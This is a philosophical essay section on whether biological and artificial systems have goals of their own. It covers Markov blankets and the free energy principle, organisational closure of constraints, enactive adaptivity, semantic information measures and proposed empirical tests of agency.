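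## Whether the goals belong to the system or to its describer

The modellers who gave a Pong-playing program a list of intended states knew where its goal was because they had put it there. When scientists use the free energy principle to attribute goals to a cell, they derive those goals from a probability distribution that they write down themselves. Realist philosophers think this distribution describes something in the cell, while instrumentalists think it is only a convenient way to think about the cell. Philosophers also disagree about whether returning to the same states is enough for a system to have a goal of its own. Some argue that the system must also have something at stake in reaching that goal.

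### Two uses of Markov blankets

Markov blankets were first used to make predictions from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend directly on it. The blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Suppose the walker draws a network to predict whether the shop is open. The day of the week affects whether it is open, which affects whether its lights are on. A power cut also affects the lights. The blanket of "open" is the day, the lights and the power cut. Once she knows these three, looking at the street lamps won't improve her prediction. The day of the week is part of this blanket, but it doesn't form a boundary around the shop.

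Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call this a **Pearl blanket**, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They contrast it with a **Friston blanket**, a boundary in the world that separates a thing from its surroundings, such as the membrane between a cell and the water around it. In their view, writers on the free energy principle shift from the first meaning to the second. Allen and Friston, for example, wrote on one page that a boundary "can be described as" a blanket, and on the next that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".

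Bruineberg and colleagues trace the slide to Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. After the soup had settled, Friston recorded which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their parents, children and co-parents to find the blanket. In a picture of the soup, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a membrane. This is unsurprising, because the particles are crowded together and mostly affect their neighbours. The record also covers only electrochemical influences, although the simulation includes Newtonian forces. The method finds a blanket only after someone has decided what is inside. If the walker starts from "lights" instead of "open", the blanket becomes "open" and "power cut".

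A scientist can use Markov blankets to reason about a system without claiming that the system has one. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this use but object to philosophical conclusions that need a blanket in the world, such as the claim by Kirchhoff and others that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a sort of agent that gathers evidence for its own existence. Such conclusions need extra premises about what exists, and rest mostly on them. *There is no "inference within a model"*, a commentary on their article, goes further and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head.

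These criticisms do not make blankets arbitrary. Whether two quantities are independent given a third is a fact about how they vary, and Aguilera and colleagues could test for this independence and often found it missing. The philosopher Andy Clark takes a modest view of this kind, treating a blanket in a model as a sign of some physical boundary that produces the independence. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, suggest a continuum between purely instrumental blankets and real ones. That would suit proponents' examples, which range from the surface of a cell to a selection of web pages around a province.

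### The same equations for different things

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, approaches the question through another piece of mathematics, the Lotka–Volterra equations:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = gxy − cy

During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped, and the biologist Umberto d'Ancona found that predatory fish became more common and their prey less so. Vito Volterra explained this with a model in which the average number of predators is proportional to the growth rate of the prey, and the average number of prey is proportional to the death rate of the predators. Fishing lowers the prey's growth rate and raises the predators' death rate, so when it stops, predators should increase and prey decrease. Alfred Lotka had already used equations of the same form for chemical reactions, with concentrations in place of population sizes.

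Andrews calls a model's equations its **structure** and their interpretation its **construal**. Only the two together can be true or false. On this view the free energy principle is just a structure, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is true, and its lack of content is not a fault. People have combined it with construals that disagree about whether the brain represents the world and whether materialism or dualism is correct. If the same mathematics fits all of these, we cannot use it to decide whether a cell's preferences are its own, because "preference" belongs to the construal. Andrews compares a system's preference for its probable states to a cat's liking for a laptop and a ball's liking for rolling downhill, which the mathematics does not distinguish.

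The philosopher Daniel Williams argues that proponents of the free energy principle equivocate when they reason that anything that persists must minimise free energy, and therefore that the brain is an organ for minimising it. The premise uses "minimise free energy" to redescribe the fact that something persists, whereas the conclusion uses it to explain *how* the brain keeps an animal alive. The redescription may well apply to everything that persists, but it reveals nothing about how brains work. The explanation would reveal a great deal, but minimising free energy in that sense is not a condition of existence, since things can persist in other ways. Similarly, every household that stays solvent spends no more than it earns in the long run, but many have never drawn up a budget. Andrews agrees that the principle by itself offers no causal hypothesis.

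Critics accuse proponents of the free energy principle of confusing a map with the territory it describes. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that this charge is itself a fallacy. They say the principle is a map, but a map of things that look as if they carry maps of their own. This is a fair defence of the practice, since a biographer who describes her subject's diary has not confused the biography with the diary. But the biographer can read the diary to check her description, whereas the proponents claim only that a cell looks as if it has beliefs. They avoid the confusion by giving up the stronger claim that the cell actually has them.

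A realist about a cell's beliefs needs evidence from inside the cell, and there is some for *E. coli*. The bacterium adds small chemical groups to its receptors and removes them, which leaves a short-lived record of recent food concentrations. Mutants that cannot do this are poor at following a gradient. So it is reasonable to say that something in the bacterium stands for how much food there was a moment ago. But this is a record of its surroundings, not of its goal, and biologists found it by studying receptors rather than by deriving it from the fact that bacteria persist.

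Another response is to limit the principle's more ambitious claims to a smaller class of systems. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), which draws on earlier work by Kirchhoff and others, distinguishes "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulums that synchronise can be modelled as inferring each other's states, but this is only a description, and neither pendulum can change its relation to the other. A bacterium can change its relation to its surroundings by swimming away, and modellers can describe it as choosing actions with low expected free energy. The distinction is sensible, but it must rest on something about how the bacterium is organised, since a weathervane's usual directions also have low expected free energy.

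### Control without anything at stake

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, describes a control centre near Reading that keeps the voltage of Britain's power lines at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, it can signal a power station in Wales to release water from a mountain reservoir. The centre looks more like an organism than a thermostat does, because it forecasts demand and bad weather and depends on its own success to keep running. It runs on electricity, and its backup generators would eventually stop in a long blackout.

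Nave thinks the centre is still fundamentally different from a cell. If the power fails, the centre's chips and wires stay as they are, and it can start again when the power returns. But a cell's existence depends on its own activity. Its enzymes and membrane are unstable and constantly need repair or replacement, which only the activity they make possible can provide. If that activity stops for long, the cell falls apart and cannot be restarted.

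This is the basis of the **organisational** account of goals and of the closely related **enactive** account, which holds that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves. Both rest on roughly the following argument.

1. A system has an end of its own only if reaching it matters to the system itself, and not just to a maker, user or observer.
2. Success does not matter to a system that would go on existing unchanged if it failed.
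3. Many stable systems would go on existing unchanged if they failed, so stability is not enough.
4. A living system produces the parts on which its activity depends, and it falls apart if that activity stops.
5. Its activity therefore matters to the system itself, and succeeds or fails according to whether it keeps the system going.
6. So a living system has at least one end of its own, which is to go on existing.

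The first three steps explain why the thermostat has no goal of its own. If the house freezes, the householder is cold but the thermostat is unharmed. The three steps do not yet distinguish cells from flames and hurricanes, which also stop existing when their activity stops.

| System | What its activity maintains | What it gets from outside | What is left if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Heat that melts and vaporises more wax | Wax, wick and air | An intact candle |
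| Hurricane | Low pressure that draws in moist air | A warm sea | Ordinary air and cloud |
| Thermostat | The temperature of the house | Its parts, power and setting | An intact thermostat |
| Living cell | Its own enzymes and membrane | Food and other materials | Decaying parts |

Organisational theorists distinguish the cell from the flame by its **constraints**, structures that channel a process without being used up in it. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, illustrate the idea with Stuart Kauffman's example of a cannon, whose barrel directs the force of an explosion so that it launches the ball. A foundry has to make the barrel, whereas a cell's enzymes help to make the membrane that keeps them together. A system has **closure of constraints** when its constraints depend on one another in a circle like this, even though matter and energy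 flow through it. A flame lacks this closure because it does not make its wick.

Terrence Deacon makes a similar distinction. He thinks flames and whirlpools are products of their surroundings, with no structure of their own that works to keep them going. His simplest system with a goal is a hypothetical "autogen". In it, some molecules help make one another and produce material for a shell, which stops them from drifting apart. Either process alone would soon run down, but each prevents the other from doing so.

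The organisational account also shows why the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Barandiaran and Rama explain the heart's function by what the rest of the body relies on it to do. The liver, lungs and blood vessels need it to pump at a suitable rate, or they fail and the heart fails with them. In the same way, the frog's body relies on its snapping to bring in nutrients, so snapping at a pellet is a mistake even if the frog's movements are perfect. On the rival account in biology, it is a mistake because natural selection favoured snapping for the food it brought. The two accounts usually agree, but only the organisational one applies to an organism with no evolutionary history.

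### Degrees of success and changes of form

Self-production alone gives a very crude standard, since a cell is either still producing itself or not. The enactive philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added **adaptivity**, a system's capacity to distinguish changes that move it towards the limits of its viability from changes that move it away, and to act on the difference. Viability is the capacity to go on existing as the same kind of system. Suppose two cells each have enough energy for ten hours. One behaves the same way until its energy runs out. The other starts searching for food when its store is low and still falling. Both produce themselves, but only the second is adaptive, so for it some situations are worse than others well before any is fatal.

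Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer also argue that the free energy principle leaves out an essential feature of living things, which change what kind of system they are. Their examples, as reported in *The Problem of Meaning*, include metamorphosis, embryonic development and symbiosis. A caterpillar does not survive by returning to the typical states of a caterpillar. Even the path-based version of the principle assumes a fixed rule of change, whereas the critics argue that new organs and habits change which quantities matter.

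*The Problem of Meaning* replies that it is too soon to call the two approaches incompatible. Some systems move through temporary patterns without settling into any, so their history continues to affect them. Models based on free energy might be able to describe such systems, but nobody seems to have built such models yet, so the reply amounts to a research proposal.

### Goals that metabolism does not set

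People want many things that do nothing for their survival, and some that shorten their lives. Barandiaran and Rama explain this by arguing that habits, like metabolism, maintain themselves. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water that carves it deeper. The more often someone has a cigarette with her morning coffee, the stronger the connections and routines that lead to the next one. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a large web of habits that support one another can form an identity with its own conditions for continuing. Particular goals are temporary attractors within this web, and they are nested, so that reaching for a cup serves making coffee, which serves a morning routine.

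Not every movement that ends at an attractor counts. For behaviour to be truly directed at a goal, they require three things:

- The system must start an action in relation to the goal.
- It must adjust the action, or try another method, when something interferes.
- It must end the action in a suitable way, by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up coherently.

The marble fails at the end if not before, since it stops at the bottom of the bowl without registering anything.

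Their test case is a mistake that babies make. A baby repeatedly finds a toy under cover A. An adult then hides it under cover B while the baby watches, and the baby reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama think babies who do this meet all three requirements, and that the mistake is a failure to coordinate the baby's goals with its habits of looking and reaching. This seems a better description than one based on survival, because failing to find a toy doesn't threaten the baby's survival.

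The account is less helpful when levels conflict. The smoker's habit keeps itself going while damaging the lungs it depends on. The next cigarette is a failure by the standard of her metabolism but a success by the standard of the habit. Barandiaran and Rama can appeal to her habits as a whole, but smoking may fit well with the rest of them. It is also hard to see how the account covers someone who goes against all her habits, such as a cautious person who runs into a burning house to save a stranger.

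### Scrambling what a system knows

In 2018 the physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to measure how much a system's existence depends on information about its surroundings. The method compares what happens to the system with what would happen if someone scrambled that information.

1. Take the probabilities of the system's starting states and those of its surroundings, including how the two are correlated.
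2. Calculate the entropy of the system's states at some later time. Its viability V is minus this entropy, so a system that stays within a few states has high viability.
3. Break the correlation by pairing the system's states with those of the surroundings at random, and change nothing else.
4. Run the same dynamics again. The value of the information is

ΔV = V(original) − V(scrambled)

Suppose food is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a cell, and a molecule inside the cell always matches the correct side. The molecule carries 0.69 nats of information about the food. The cell swims to the food and survives, after which it is equally likely to be in any of four states, so its final entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If we scramble the pairing between molecule and food, the molecule is wrong half the time, and half of the cells starve. Suppose the remains of a starved cell are equally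 likely to be in any of 1,000 other states. The final entropy is then 4.84 nats, so the information added 3.45 nats of viability.

A system can also have information that does not affect its survival. The cell might contain a pigment that always matches the colour of the light, red or blue, which would double its information to 1.39 nats. If scrambling the pigment has no effect on survival, the cell still needs only 0.69 nats to stay as viable as before. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this necessary part **semantic information**. A stone's temperature is correlated with that of the hillside it sits on, but scrambling this correlation would not change the stone's chances of staying intact, so the stone has almost no semantic information. A second version of the measure scrambles the information that a system acquires over time, which suits animals that keep observing their surroundings.

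This measure improves on the synchronisation maps of the free energy principle because it counts a correlation only if the system's persistence depends on it, whether or not an observer finds the information interesting or useful. But it does not fully provide the norms that enactive philosophers want. A frozen cell has lower entropy than a living one, so information that led a cell into freezing water could count as valuable. One can replace entropy with the probability of being alive, but then someone has to decide which states count as alive. The result also depends on when persistence is measured. Pacific salmon use the smell of their home stream to find it, spawn there and die. If the test is whether the fish is alive a month later, this information has negative value.

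Even with a perfect definition of viability, the measure would show only that a system persists *because* of certain information, not that persisting is good for the system. That claim comes from the philosophical argument, and we can use the measure to determine how much information matters only if we accept that claim.

### Four conditions and some proposed tests

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to make the organisational account testable for biologists. They complain that writers use "agency" for several different things, and they distinguish four conditions.

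| Condition | What a system must do | What does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produce and maintain the constraints it needs to continue | Order without self-maintained constraints |
| Goal-directedness | Compensate for disturbances in ways that favour its viability | Settling into equilibrium, or a goal that someone else assigned |
| Agency | Adjust its dealings with its surroundings by means of its own anticipation | Feedback with fixed variables |
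| Open-endedness | Create new variables, abilities or standards | Tuning within a fixed set of possibilities |

López-Díaz and Gershenson use "goal-directedness" much more narrowly than most of the literature, which applies it to thermostats and torpedoes. They hold that agency requires anticipation, as Davoody Beni and Friston hold that temporal depth does, but add that the organism must produce and maintain the machinery that anticipates. They do not think every system meets the four conditions in a fixed order. A chemical system, for example, can have a kind of memory without autonomy.

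To test for autonomy, researchers first choose a phenomenon, boundary and timescale. They then identify the constraints and draw a diagram showing which constraints produce or repair others. They disable each constraint in turn to see whether the effect is specific or just general damage, and whether the system restores what it has lost. Finally, they repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and timescales.

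One proposed score, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns *interpreters*, the structures that link a signal to its effect, such as a receptor. Each interpreter i gets a weight W(i) for its importance to viability:

SCI = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)

Here internal(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter and 0 otherwise, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and control and 0 otherwise. If a cell depends on three working interpreters with weights 5, 3 and 2, and experimenters supply the last, it scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. A thermostat scores 0 because a factory made its sensor and switch.

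Showing that a system anticipates requires two results. Measuring certain internal states must improve predictions of the system's future viability, and disrupting those states must make its actions less adaptive. If only the first holds, the states may be a by-product. They may be part of ordinary feedback if only the second holds. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single large cell that explores and finds food without a nervous system, is a candidate for these tests. If waves of calcium guide it, disturbing them should impair its search even when the trail of food is intact. Artificial polymer vesicles also grow and reproduce, but López-Díaz and Gershenson expect them to score low on both tests, which would show that a thing can multiply without being an agent.

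They also say that their account of agency would be in doubt if the systems they class as strongly agentive turned out only to adjust settings within a fixed arrangement of sensors and controls. This gives the account an advantage over definitions that fit any behaviour. But the tests are still proposals, and they call the programme preliminary. The weights in the index also depend on importance to viability, so the index assumes that survival is the relevant standard and cannot be used to argue for it.

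### Is survival a standard or only a result?

A sceptic can accept every fact about closure and still deny that a cell has a goal. The cell persists only if it takes in food, but a forest fire also persists only if it reaches more trees, and it even dries them out in advance. Yet we do not usually think that rain is bad for the fire. If "bad for the cell" means only "likely to stop the cell from persisting", the phrase adds nothing to the physical description. If it means more, the argument needs a reason to move from what keeps a thing going to what is good for it, and there is none in step 5, where the move is made.

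Organisational theorists would answer that the fire doesn't build the constraints that sustain it. But Cusimano and Sterner, whose objection Nahas and Sachs discuss, argue that what counts as a constraint depends on the researcher's interests. With a suitable description, even a candle flame might have closure. Nahas and Sachs think this matters little to a biologist, who can use closure as a model wherever it is useful. It matters more to a philosopher who wants to use closure to determine which things really have goals, because the describer's choices would then decide the answer, as they did with Markov blankets.

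The difficulty is less serious than it was for as-if goals, which an observer can invent for any system. A thermostat does not replace its worn parts, and a cell's enzymes decay, however an observer describes them. Closure therefore marks a real difference between cells and thermostats, even if flames and storms are borderline cases. Neither the scrambling test nor the Semantic Closure Index could settle whether this difference gives the cell a stake in what happens to it.

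If a salmon's only end is to go on existing, then swimming upstream to spawn is a disastrous error. The end could belong to the lineage instead of the fish, but a lineage has no membrane and repairs nothing, so it is not clear that it has closure. A hunger striker is a harder case, because she understands that she may die and her purpose is to change a law. Closure may explain how creatures came to have anything at stake, but it does not follow that everything they pursue is a form of staying alive.

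The account allows some artefacts to have goals, although some critics suspect it of excluding them all by definition. It excludes the thermostat because a thermostat continues to exist when it fails, not because someone made it. A machine that had to keep rebuilding its own decaying parts would qualify. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat xenobots, which biologists make from living frog cells, as candidates for an intermediate category. But meeting the account's condition would give a machine only one kind of end. Suppose a chess computer had to replace its own chips every day. On this account, it would then have its own survival as an end, but winning at chess would be no more its own goal than before, unless it needed to win to get new chips.
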